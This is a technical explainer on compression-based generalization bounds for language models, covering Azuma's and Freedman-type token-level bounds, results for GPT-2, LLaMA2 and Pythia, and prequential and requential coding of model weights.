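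In their abstract, Lotfi and colleagues ask whether language models generalize or "simply parrot their training corpora". They take their bounds to indicate that language models can discover regularities that carry over to new text. This is correct for the compressed model, because the bound rules out, with high confidence, that the model is a lookup table that can only guess on new documents.

The compressed model's size already shows that it can't recite its training data. OpenWebText is 38 gigabytes of text, and a 15-kilobyte code has about 0.015 bits for each document. The theorem adds a numerical guarantee of how well the model will do on new documents.

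That number is not hard to reach by counting words. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for a SubLoRA model and for some simple tables. The SubLoRA model had a bound of 10.49 bits per token. A table of how often each token occurs, which ignores context, had a bound of 11.3. A table that also uses the previous token had a bound of 10.5, about the same as the SubLoRA model's.

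A frequency table could probably have had a non-vacuous document-level bound too. Storing each of GPT-2's 50,257 token frequencies at one of 16 levels takes about 200,000 bits. A description of that length adds a margin of about 1.75 bits, which would bring the bound to around 13 bits per token. Such a table does generalize, since common words in one part of the web are common in the rest, but this would reassure few people who worry about parroting.

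They are concerned about ordinary models, which are large enough to store a lot of text. The 2023 bound for an ordinary GPT-2 is vacuous, so it doesn't settle whether the model does more than recite its training text. The held-out loss of 4.35 is far better evidence that it does, and measuring that loss requires no compression. But a model can have a low average loss on new text and still reproduce some of its training documents word for word.

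Compression may also remove the memorization that is in dispute. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that were either produced by short formulas or random. A model can only memorize the random sequences, because they have no pattern. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the patterned ones. If language behaves the same way, a heavily compressed GPT-2 has kept mostly general patterns and lost most of what the original had memorized, so it is a poor stand-in for the original on questions about memorization.

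## How can dependent tokens count as separate data points?

The document-level bound for GPT-2 required extreme compression because OpenWebText has only about 8 million documents. The same corpus has about 9 billion tokens, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues used a different inequality that allows this dependence and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models that write fluent text, including LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, these bounds limit only the tokenwise risk, which covers contexts already in the corpus.

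### Surprises with a mean of zero

Suppose a text so far ends in "the United", and under the text distribution the next word is "States" with probability 80% and "Kingdom" with probability 20%. A model gives these words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so its loss is 1 bit on "States" and 2 bits on "Kingdom", and its expected loss is 1.2 bits. We define the surprise as the expected loss minus the actual loss. It is 0.2 bits if the next word is "States" and −0.8 bits if it is "Kingdom", so its mean is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

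Each surprise has mean zero for every context and every fixed model, because it is the loss minus its expected value in that context. Earlier text can change how large the next surprise might be, but not its mean. Mathematicians call these surprises martingale differences and their running total a martingale. Similarly, a gambler who plays only fair games can choose each game based on earlier results, but the expected net winnings from the next game are still zero.

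The losses themselves can be correlated within a document. A document full of chemical formulas may have a high loss on every token, so its 1,000 tokens are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about how hard documents are. Subtracting the expected loss at each position removes this shared difficulty. This lets the tokens count as separate data points, but it also removes the information about how documents differ.

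### Azuma's inequality

Let $Z_i$ be the surprise at token $i$, and suppose the loss on that token lies in a range of width $\Delta_i$. For a model fixed in advance and a corpus of $m$ tokens, Azuma's inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i \ge t\Big] \le e^{-2mt^2/\hat\Delta^2}, \qquad \hat\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Delta_i^2$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with tokens in place of documents.

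The proof starts from the expected value of $e^{\lambda(Z_1+\dots+Z_m)}$ for some positive number $\lambda$. If the surprises were independent, this would be a product of $m$ separate expected values. With dependent tokens, we can still remove one factor at a time, starting from the end. Given all the earlier text, $Z_m$ has a mean of zero and a range of width $\Delta_m$, so the expected value of $e^{\lambda Z_m}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2\Delta_m^2/8}$. We take out that factor and repeat the step for $Z_{m-1}$, then for every earlier token, which gives

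$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_1+\dots+Z_m)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 m\hat\Delta^2/8}$$

A positive quantity with a small expected value is rarely large. The chance that the surprises add up to at least $mt$ is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda mt+\lambda^2 m\hat\Delta^2/8}$. Setting $\lambda = 4t/\hat\Delta^2$ minimizes this bound and gives Azuma's inequality.

### The bound for a trained model

Training chooses the model using the whole corpus, so the surprises of the trained model need not have a mean of zero. The union bound solves this as it did for documents, with Azuma's inequality in place of Hoeffding's and the same prior weights $P(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

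$$T(h) \le \hat R(h) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{1}{\delta P(h)}}$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the model's average loss on the corpus, and $T(h)$ is the tokenwise risk. If $\ell_h(X_i)$ is the model's loss on token $X_i$ in the context $x_{<i}$, then

$$T(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(X_i)\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]$$

Each context stays as it is in the corpus, and the expectation is over the tokens that the text distribution might have produced next.

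A token's context is, in principle, the entire corpus before it. But the process draws documents independently, so each token depends only on the earlier tokens in its own document. Lotfi and colleagues also prevent the model from using anything before the last end-of-text token.

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) had already combined a prior with Azuma's inequality in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, where they proved a bound that covers distributions over models. Lotfi and colleagues describe their contribution as making such a bound practical for language models.

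Azuma's inequality requires limits on the widths $\Delta_i$ that are fixed in advance, but in their method the widths depend on random text, because an added layer in the model chooses a different amount of prediction smoothing for each context. Setting a minimum amount of smoothing would fix this. The smoothing weights they plot are roughly 0.05 to 0.15, which correspond to widths of 19.9 to 18.1 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary. Using the largest of these widths for every token would make the margin at most about 10% wider.

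### How many bits the larger sample allows

Suppose the loss has a range of 20 bits, and a margin of up to 5 bits would keep the bound informative. For GPT-2, that would be true of any model with a loss of up to about 10.6 bits per token on the corpus, since uniform guessing scores 15.62. If the description length is $L$ bits and we ignore the small term for $\delta$, the longest allowed description satisfies

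$$5 = 20\sqrt{\frac{L\log 2}{2m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{2m}{\log 2}\Big(\frac{5}{20}\Big)^2 \approx 0.18\,m$$

Each data point therefore pays for about 0.18 bits of the model's description, which gives the limits in this table.

| Data points | Number | Longest description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText documents | 8.0 million | 181 kilobytes |
| OpenWebText tokens | 9 billion | 203 megabytes |
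| Amber tokens | 1.2 trillion | 27 gigabytes |

For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, counting documents as data points allows about 0.01 bits per parameter, while counting tokens allows about 13. A 16-bit file of its weights takes 248 megabytes, which exceeds the 203-megabyte limit, but GPT-2 small predicts well enough to allow a margin of more than 5 bits. If its loss on the corpus is close to its held-out loss of 4.35 bits per token, even the uncompressed 16-bit file would give a bound of about 10 bits.

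### Results for GPT-2 and LLaMA2

With so many more bits available, SubLoRA's extreme compression was no longer worthwhile. It gave GPT-2 small a token-level bound of 10.49 bits per token, while an improved version of LoRA without the random projection gave 7.85. Among the methods that restrict training, Monarch matrices gave the best bound, 7.65. They replace each large weight matrix with two matrices made of small blocks and a fixed reordering between them. Simply rounding the weights of the publicly available GPT-2 small gave 7.61.

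For LLaMA2, Lotfi and colleagues used public versions with weights rounded to about 2 bits each by a method called QuIP#. QuIP methods first multiply the weights by random matrices to make them easier to round, then pick rounded values that change each layer's output as little as possible on sample inputs. According to *QuIP#* (2024), the method's 2-bit models were nearly as good as the 3-bit models from a rival method, whose own 2-bit models were unusable.

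The table gives the bounds on the 1.2-trillion-token Amber corpus and a rough estimate of how much the model's description length contributes to each. Uniform guessing would score 14.97 bits per token.

| Model | Bound | Bound for chat version | Estimated margin from description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.54 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 4.77 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.40 | 3.4 |

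Lotfi and colleagues give 6.39 for the 70B model in their main results, but their full results give 6.14 for that model and 6.40 for its chat version. The error rates listed beside 6.39 match the chat version's exactly, so the main results seem to contain the wrong row.

The 7B model's margin can be estimated from its size. At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters take 1.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the square root in the bound is about

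$$\sqrt{\frac{1.4\times10^{10}\times0.693}{2\times1.2\times10^{12}}} \approx 0.064$$

The bound is close to its lowest when the smoothing weight is also about 0.064. The loss then has a range of 18.8 bits, and the margin is about 1.2 bits. Estimating the corpus loss from 10,000 random tokens adds 0.23 bits. Subtracting both from 4.28 leaves a loss of about 2.85 bits per token, which agrees with the losses of roughly 2.6 to 3.0 that Lotfi and colleagues plot for the LLaMA models.

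The 70B model has a lower loss on Amber, but its description is ten times as long. Its margin is about 2.2 bits wider than the 7B model's, which far outweighs the lower loss. Rounding the 7B model's weights less coarsely also raises its bound, from 4.28 at 2 bits per weight to 4.49 at 4 bits.

The bound limits the error rate of the 7B model's top prediction to 47.5%, so the model picks the right next token at least 52.5% of the time, averaged over the contexts in Amber. The best document-level bound for GPT-2 guaranteed an accuracy of only 3.59%.

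Lotfi and colleagues do not know whether LLaMA2 was trained on the text in Amber. The bound is valid either way, because it covers every model the coding scheme can describe. If LLaMA2 had not been trained on any of Amber, Azuma's inequality would apply to it directly and the description length would not matter. The 7B model's bound would then fall to about 3.1 bits per token.

The chat versions of LLaMA2 are trained further for dialogue, and their bounds are about 0.26 bits higher. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this training hurts generalization on next-token prediction. But a chat model has as many parameters as its base model and almost the same margin, so the difference comes from a higher loss on Amber, which anyone can measure without a theorem. A model trained to answer questions will predict ordinary web pages less well, and this tells us little about the quality of its answers.

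### Comparison with Markov chains

A Markov chain of order $k$ predicts the next token from the previous $k$ tokens, using a table of how often each token followed that sequence. Lotfi and colleagues used OpenWebText to compute the same kind of bound for these tables and for GPT-2 models whose input was limited to the previous $k$ tokens.

| Previous tokens visible | GPT-2 small, rounded | Markov chain |
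|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The tables have better bounds than GPT-2 with zero or one token of context. With longer contexts, GPT-2's bound improves and the tables' bounds get worse. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the number of statistics that a table must store for longer contexts. The comparison shows that GPT-2's bound of 7.6 reflects more than word frequencies and common pairs.

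The comparison puts the longer tables at a disadvantage, though. The researchers built them from only a million tokens, about one in 9,000 of those in OpenWebText, so most of the corpus's four-token contexts would be missing. A standard model of this type would fall back on a shorter context when the full one was missing. The paper's tables only mix in a small share of uniform guessing, which is probably a large part of why the bound reaches 22.4, well above the 15.62 for uniform guessing alone.

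GPT-2's own results are better evidence that it uses context, because its bound falls steadily as it is given more tokens of context. But most of the improvement comes from the first few tokens. Going from four tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound by only 0.3 bits, so a bound of 7.6 bits is weak evidence that the model can follow a long argument or even a paragraph.

### A useless model with a good bound

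The tokenwise risk measures the model's loss only on contexts from the corpus. If the context always determined the next token, redrawing the token would give the same one. The tokenwise risk would then equal the average loss on the corpus for every model, including one that had memorized the corpus.

This can cause serious trouble. Suppose every document starts with a random three-token serial number, followed by 1,000 tokens that are all "yes" or all "no", depending on a coin toss. After the first "yes" or "no", the context determines the rest. Now consider a table that stores the serial number and answer for each of 8 million documents. At every position, it predicts the stored answer if the document's serial number is in the table and guesses uniformly if not.

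With GPT-2's vocabulary, each entry takes about 48 bits, so the table takes 48 megabytes. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, its loss on the corpus is about 0.2 bits per token. The margin for 8 billion tokens is about 2.4 bits, so the bound is about 2.6 bits per token, lower than any of the LLaMA2 bounds. The bound is correct, because redrawing a token in one of the stored documents almost always gives the same token. On a new document, however, the serial number will almost certainly not be in the table, and the table's loss will be 15.62 bits per token.

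The document-level formula uses 8 million data points instead of 8 billion, which makes the margin about 32 times as wide. The resulting bound for this table is about 77 bits per token, which is vacuous, as it should be for a model that has learned nothing about new documents.

Repeated text has a similar effect. Azuma's inequality allows documents to depend on each other, but the expected loss at each position is then conditional on all the earlier documents. If a 1,000-token page is a copy of an earlier one, each next token is almost certain, so the copy adds 1,000 tokens to the count but hardly tests the model.

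### The reply from the entropy of text

Lotfi and colleagues state that their bound does not cover new contexts. They argue that it is still informative because real text is far from the extreme case in which each context allows only one next token. Many words have synonyms, and a new sentence can begin in many ways, so a model that has only memorized which token came next will often be wrong when that token is redrawn for the same context.

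They support this by measuring entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the next token when its probabilities are known. The true probabilities are unknown, so they used LLaMA2-7B's predictions on contexts from Amber. The entropy was high for a large share of tokens, especially at the start of a text. It tended to fall later in the text but was as high at position 768 as at position 128.

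Simple memorization does lead to a high tokenwise risk when entropy is high. Suppose a redrawn token matches the original half the time. A table that stores every context in OpenWebText, again with a smoothing weight of 0.1, has a loss of 0.15 bits on a match and 18.9 bits otherwise. Its tokenwise risk is about 9.5 bits per token, compared with a loss of 0.15 bits per token on the corpus.

LLaMA2-7B's entropy may be higher than that of the text, because a model can be unsure of the next token when a better predictor would be nearly certain. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) describe accurate estimates of the entropy of language from models of this type as currently computationally infeasible.

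The theorem would not limit the difference between tokenwise risk and population risk even if entropy were measured perfectly. High entropy means that a model can't do well by storing one continuation for each context, but a model that predicts alternative next words well in familiar documents may still predict poorly in unfamiliar ones. The difference between the two risks is probably small for well-trained language models, but the evidence for this comes from held-out tests. As calculated earlier, a test on 10,000 held-out documents would bound the loss of the ordinary GPT-2 small at 4.64 bits per token, about 3 bits lower than the token-level bound for the rounded model. The held-out bound also applies to new documents.

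### The correlation with other tasks

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that tokenwise risk predicts how well models do on other tasks. They estimated this risk for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody can redraw tokens from the process that produced Amber, so they had LLaMA2-7B generate the next tokens for 10,000 samples. They then compared the estimates with the models' published scores on standard datasets. The correlation was 97.9% with average accuracy and 99.1% with average perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text.

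The test covers only four models, all from one family in which the larger ones are better at nearly everything, so any quantity that changes steadily with size would do well on it. For example, in the same published scores, the logarithm of the number of parameters has a correlation of about 97%, ignoring the sign, with both average accuracy and average perplexity.

The correlation isn't specific to tokenwise risk either. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models that compressed text better, which is equivalent to having lower loss on it, tended to perform better on other tasks. Ordinary held-out loss should therefore show the same correlation.

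These figures also concern an estimate of the tokenwise risk, not the bound on it. In a second comparison, Lotfi and colleagues used the bounds themselves and found correlations of 98.9% with perplexity and 99.4% with error, but for only three models, all compressed with SubLoRA. But their bounds for the three ordinary GPT-2 models rise from 7.61 to 8.50 to 10.47 bits per token as the models grow from 124 million to 774 million parameters, while the published task scores improve. A developer who chose the model with the lowest bound would therefore get the one with the worst task scores.

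### When familiar contexts are enough

Some uses of a model begin with contexts from its training data. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of antibody design, in which biologists change some of the amino acids in a known antibody. A language model trained on antibody sequences can propose the changes. For three such models with 94 million to 377 million parameters, the token-level bounds were 1.62 to 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing among 29 tokens.

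The match is close for the first change to a known sequence. After that, the sequence up to the next position may no longer appear in the corpus, in which case the bound does not cover it. The same thing happens when a language model generates text, because the context soon includes enough of its own output that it appears in no document.

### Covering new contexts

One way to cover new contexts is to go back to counting longer pieces of text. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats each full context window of text as one data point. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) derives a bound for models that write out their reasoning and counts each complete sequence as one data point. Both approaches lose most of the increase in sample size that made the token-level bounds much tighter.

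Another option is to assume more about the text. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) assumes the data are Markovian, so only a limited stretch of recent text affects what comes next. If the influence of earlier text also faded quickly, distant parts of a document would be almost independent, and a long corpus would contain a representative sample of contexts. But a name on the first page of a novel can affect the last page. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes that extending such theories to dependent data usually requires ergodicity, which roughly means that one long sample eventually represents the whole process. It adds that natural language probably violates this assumption.

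Lotfi and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work, using the independence between documents and the martingale structure within them. The part of the margin that accounts for which documents were sampled would still depend on the number of documents. But it could be much narrower than in the 2023 bound, because a document's average loss usually varies far less than the 19-bit range that bound must allow for.

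## Do the bounds tighten as models grow?

The LLaMA2 bounds got worse as the models grew, from 4.28 bits per token at 7 billion parameters to 6.14 at 70 billion. But they all used the same corpus, Amber, which has about 170 tokens for each parameter of the smallest model and only 17 for each parameter of the largest. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fairer comparison would use a larger corpus for each larger model.

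The Chinchilla scaling laws, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, suggest how fast the training set should grow with the model. For a fixed amount of computation, a model reaches its lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Researchers call this compute-optimal training.

The margin in a token-level bound depends on the model's description length per training token, or complexity:

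$$C = \frac{L(h)\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Here $L(h)$ is the description length in bits and $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each of a model's $N$ parameters takes $b$ bits and $m = 20N$. The term for $\delta$ is negligible, so

$$C \approx \frac{bN\log 2}{20N} = \frac{b\log 2}{20}$$

A model a thousand times as large, trained on a thousand times as much text, has the same complexity per token because the number of parameters cancels out. Azuma's inequality therefore gives it the same margin, and its bound can be lower only because its training loss is lower. To prove that the generalization gap itself shrinks, we need either an inequality that uses more than the complexity and the range of the loss, or a code that takes fewer bits per parameter as models grow. Finzi and colleagues worked on both in their 2025 paper.

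### Using the variation in the loss

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, which is about 12 nats per token for a smoothed model with GPT-2's vocabulary. Most losses differ from their expected value by much less than that. Freedman's inequality, a standard result about martingales, accounts for this by using the variance. When the variance is small, Freedman's margin is roughly proportional to $C$, whereas Azuma's is proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. If $C$ is 0.01, $\sqrt{C}$ is ten times as large.

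The variance in Freedman's inequality is the variance of the loss when the text distribution redraws the next token, and nobody knows that distribution. Finzi and colleagues therefore proved a version that uses only quantities we can compute. At each position $k$, let $\ell_k$ be the model's actual loss and $\mu_k$ the loss it would expect if its own predictions were correct. Let $\Delta$ be a limit on how far $\ell_k$ can exceed $\mu_k$, and define

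$$A_k = \frac{\mu_k-\ell_k}{\Delta}$$

This number is never below −1. The proof works like a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and chooses a stake $s$ between 0 and 1. At each token, the game multiplies the gambler's money by $(1+sA_k)\,e^{-s\mathbb{E}[A_k]}$, where the expectation is over the next token given its context. Since $1+x$ is never more than $e^x$, the expected multiplier is

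$$(1+s\,\mathbb{E}[A_k])\,e^{-s\mathbb{E}[A_k]} \le 1$$

The gambler's expected money therefore never rises, so the chance of ending with at least $1/\delta$ dollars is at most $\delta$. Taking the logarithm of the final sum and rearranging shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_k]-\ell_k\big) \le \frac{\Delta}{s}\left[\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m v(sA_k)\right]$$

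where $v(a) = a-\log(1+a)$. The left side is the gap between the tokenwise risk and the average loss on the corpus. On the right, $v(a)$ is about $a^2/2$ when $a$ is small, so the sum is small if the losses stay close to what the model expected.

This holds for a model fixed in advance. For a trained model, the union bound replaces $\log(1/\delta)/m$ with $C$, as before. It also lets us choose the best stake $s$ from a list of, say, 1,000 values. This adds about 7 nats to the numerator of $C$, which is negligible compared with a description of millions of bits.

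### The four terms of the bound

NLL still needs prediction smoothing to keep it finite. With that included, Finzi and colleagues obtain

$$T(h_s) \le \hat R(h) + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C}$$

where $h_s$ is the smoothed model, $T(h_s)$ is its tokenwise risk and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\Sigma$ is a single number calculated from the $A_k$, and measures how much the losses vary.

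The first term is the original model's average loss on the corpus. In the second, $\log V$ is the loss of a uniform guess, so a model with a complexity of 0.1 adds a tenth of that loss to the bound. The third term accounts for variation in the loss, and the fourth accounts for smoothing.

In an example from Finzi and colleagues that assumes 3 bits per parameter and compute-optimal training, the gap is about 1.8 nats per token, or 2.6 bits. The complexity is $3\times0.693/20$, or about 0.104. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the second term is then roughly 1.13 nats and the smoothing term is 0.46, which leaves about 0.2 for variation. Azuma's inequality, with the best choice of smoothing, would give a gap of about 3.0 nats for the same model.

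### Four-bit Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. They used checkpoints from the compute-optimal point in training and rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error each time it rounds some of them. The bounds improved as the models grew, because the losses varied less and rounding did less damage.

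The researchers took direct measurements only for models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a fairly narrow range (a factor of about 17). They dropped the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, and interpolated the results for the two smallest, with 70 million and 160 million.

A fixed number of bits per parameter also limits how small the certified gap can get. At 4 bits, the complexity is 0.139 for every model size, and the second and fourth terms add up to 2.03 nats, or 2.9 bits per token, so the gap can't fall below that however large the model is. Less variation can reduce only the third term, which is already small in the 1.8-nat example. Most of the improvement in the bound probably comes from the lower training loss.

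### Coding the training data instead of the weights

Rounding can't remove this floor, because each weight takes at least one bit unless some weights are dropped or shared. But if a large network has learned only a little from its data, there should be a short way to describe it, even if its weights look complicated. One way is to describe how it was trained.

Prequential coding, which dates back to Philip Dawid's work in 1984, does this by storing the training data. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using its network's predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both sides then train on the batch, so their networks stay identical, and the sender encodes the next batch with the updated network. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model. The total number of bits is the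 area under the training loss curve.

This is a valid code for the model, but it is far too long to give a useful bound because it also encodes every token of the corpus. If the loss averages 3 nats per token over training, $C$ is at least 3 and the second term alone is 32 nats, whereas uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8 nats.

Researchers therefore try to separate the model's share from the data's. They subtract the number of bits that the final model would need to encode the same data:

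$$L_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th batch and $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that batch. On a graph of the loss, this is the area under the curve and above its final level.

That area can grow much more slowly than the corpus. Suppose the loss after $t$ tokens is $E + k/\sqrt{t}$ for some constants $E$ and $k$. The area above the final loss after $m$ tokens is

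$$\int_0^m\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt t}-\frac{k}{\sqrt m}\right)dt = 2k\sqrt m - k\sqrt m = k\sqrt m$$

so a hundred times as much text adds only ten times as much information to the model. Finzi and colleagues found a similar pattern for compute-optimal models, with the estimate growing roughly as $N^{0.5}$. They take this to explain why rounding does less damage to larger models: the information in a model grows more slowly than its capacity to store it.

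For small models, the prequential estimate is longer than a 4-bit code. Finzi and colleagues extrapolate the trend and expect the estimate to become shorter at about 20 billion parameters (30 billion in a caption). Both figures are well beyond the sizes of the models they measured.

If the trend continued, the complexity $C$ would fall as $N^{-0.5}$ and the certified gap would slowly approach zero. The terms with $\sqrt{C}$ matter most when $C$ is small, so the gap would shrink as $N^{-0.25}$. Cutting it to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many parameters.

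### Why the subtraction does not give a code

A model can't be decoded from the difference between two numbers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a model can extract from data, and gives two reasons why the subtraction isn't rigorous.

Both numbers are only upper limits on the lengths of the shortest possible codes, so the difference between them can be too low. Suppose the shortest code for the data and model together takes 100 bits, and the shortest code for the data takes 60 bits once the model is known. The model then accounts for about 40 bits. If our methods produce codes of 110 and 80 bits instead, the subtraction gives only 30. This could happen in practice if the exact weights contain traces of the training text that the model's predictions do not use.

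The other reason is that even if a code of the estimated length existed, decoding it might take far more computation than training the model. This matters for measuring what a computer with limited time can learn, but not for a generalization bound, which puts no limit on decoding time.

Researchers still use the subtraction. For example, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the description length of a final model, processing the data in blocks to avoid retraining the network for every new example.

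Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a variant in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that subtracts the final model's loss on held-out data instead of its training loss. They prove that the result is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. The result measures how much the model learned that applies to new examples, not the length of the model's description. Suppose a network memorizes random labels for 10,000 images in ten categories. Encoding the labels takes about 33,000 bits. The final training loss is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves about 33,000 bits, which any description of the network has to contain. Subtracting the held-out loss instead leaves about zero, because the network has learned nothing about new images. A generalization bound has to use the larger figure, because with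 a figure near zero it would wrongly guarantee that the network performs well on new images.

### What the regret theorem proves

The original difference is the prequential regret, which Yang and colleagues relate to the description length of the trained parameters under a theoretical code. If a deterministic training procedure is run on every possible set of labels for the same inputs, it produces some trained networks more often than others. A network $\theta$ that comes up with probability $T(\theta)$ has an ideal code of $\log_2(1/T(\theta))$ bits. Under the conditions of their theorem, the regret is, on average, at least the length of this code.

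The theorem doesn't produce a usable code, because nobody can calculate $T(\theta)$ for a real network. It also requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as an ideal guesser would if it knew the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights.

This condition requires a low training loss. The network has to do at least as well as the guesser, whose average loss is no higher than the irreducible uncertainty in the labels, because knowing the weights can only help. An image network that fits its training labels almost perfectly can do this, but a language model trained on its corpus in a single pass generally can't, because its training loss stays above the irreducible uncertainty of text.

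Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails when a model underfits. Three of their 99 networks for CIFAR-100 fitted fewer than a quarter of the training labels and had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on the length of any code. They leave language models to future work and mention large-scale pretraining as a case where the assumption is harder to justify.

Their generalization bound also covers only a finite test set drawn together with the training set, not the whole distribution, and it multiplies the expected regret by $2/\delta$, which is 40 at 95% confidence. The theorem makes the subtraction more credible for networks that fit their data closely, but the scaling trend that Finzi and colleagues found for language models is still an estimate.

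### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by changing what the model trains on. A prequential code is long because it has to reproduce a particular corpus, even though a different sample of similar text would have trained an equally good model. In their method, requential coding, the model generates its own training text, and the code stores only the choices that steer the model towards real language.

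The method uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student is the model being described. The teacher usually has the same design and learns from real text, and the code never includes it. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible batches of text. The random numbers come from a seed that the sender and receiver share, so both can produce the same list.
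2. The sender uses the teacher to choose one batch, following a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender stores the number of that batch in the list.
4. The student trains on the batch.

The receiver reads the number, generates that batch from its own copy of the student, and trains on it in the same way. It repeats this for every stored number to rebuild the final student exactly.

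A small example shows why this takes so few bits. Suppose the student gives four words equal probability, while the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 1. In random draws from the student, "cat" first appears at the fourth draw on average, and storing a number of about that size takes roughly 2 bits. If the teacher also gave all four words equal probability, the sender could always take the first draw and would need almost no bits, even though writing down the word itself would take 2.

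In general, the cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's distribution $P$ to the teacher's distribution $Q$. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average cost of a step is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + 2\log_2\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big) + 5.21$$

bits. The last two terms hardly matter for large batches. At a rate of 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits, and these terms add only about 35.

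The teacher has to stay slightly ahead of the student. If it is too far ahead, their predictions differ a lot and each step takes many bits, but if it is too close, the student learns little. Qiu and colleagues reduce the number of bits in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise use extra bits to follow. They also reset the teacher to a copy of the student from time to time, then train it on real text until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were.

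### Shorter codes for larger models

For compute-optimal language models, the requential code takes close to 1 bit per parameter. With GPT-2's vocabulary, reducing the rate from 4 bits per parameter to 1 cuts the second and fourth terms of the bound from 2.03 nats to 0.64. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* finds that prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones across various kinds of data, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

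Qiu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. In compute-optimal training, the bound improved as the models grew. It was also lower than the bound for 4-bit rounding, even though they assumed that rounding did not make the models worse. A lossless 2-bit code would be a harder test, since Lotfi and colleagues had already used 2-bit versions of LLaMA2. It would still be longer than a code with 1 bit per parameter.

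Bits per parameter fell roughly as a power of model size. If this continued indefinitely, the certified gap would go to zero. The fitted curve uses only the five largest models, so how far the trend extends is uncertain.

Larger models also had lower bounds when the corpus was fixed at 2 billion training tokens, which reverses the pattern for LLaMA2. At a fixed loss, a larger model has a shorter code in total, not just per parameter. Larger models learn more from each token, so the teacher needs to send less information for them to reach that loss. The same happened when Qiu and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to eight networks that learned from the same stream of text.

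They also report a certified gap of 0.26 nats for a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters on OpenWebText. This model predicts single characters from a set of 96, so the gap is not comparable with the 1.8 nats in the earlier example. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.56 nats per character. OpenWebText has about 4.2 characters per GPT-2 token, so a gap of 0.26 nats per character is equivalent to about 1.1 nats, or 1.6 bits, per GPT-2 token. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter also counts characters, so it is equivalent to fewer than five GPT-2 tokens per parameter.

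The result is still strong, because by the bound's formula a gap that small requires a code of less than half a bit per parameter, which is shorter than any code that stores each weight separately.

When training repeated the same corpus of 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass. Further passes lowered the training loss, but the requential code grew enough to outweigh that gain. A bound based on rounding the weights to 4 bits would miss this growth, because the rounded copy stays the same size regardless of the number of passes. However, the requential code can exaggerate the growth because it keeps every bit the student ever received, including information the student no longer retains.

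### A guarantee for the student

The bound applies to the student, a new model trained to imitate the teacher. The teacher, trained on real text in the ordinary way, has no short code and no comparable guarantee. The student's extra loss on real text roughly equals its divergence from the teacher, which averages about 0.05 bits per token at 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter. SubLoRA, by comparison, raised GPT-2 small's loss by about 6 bits.

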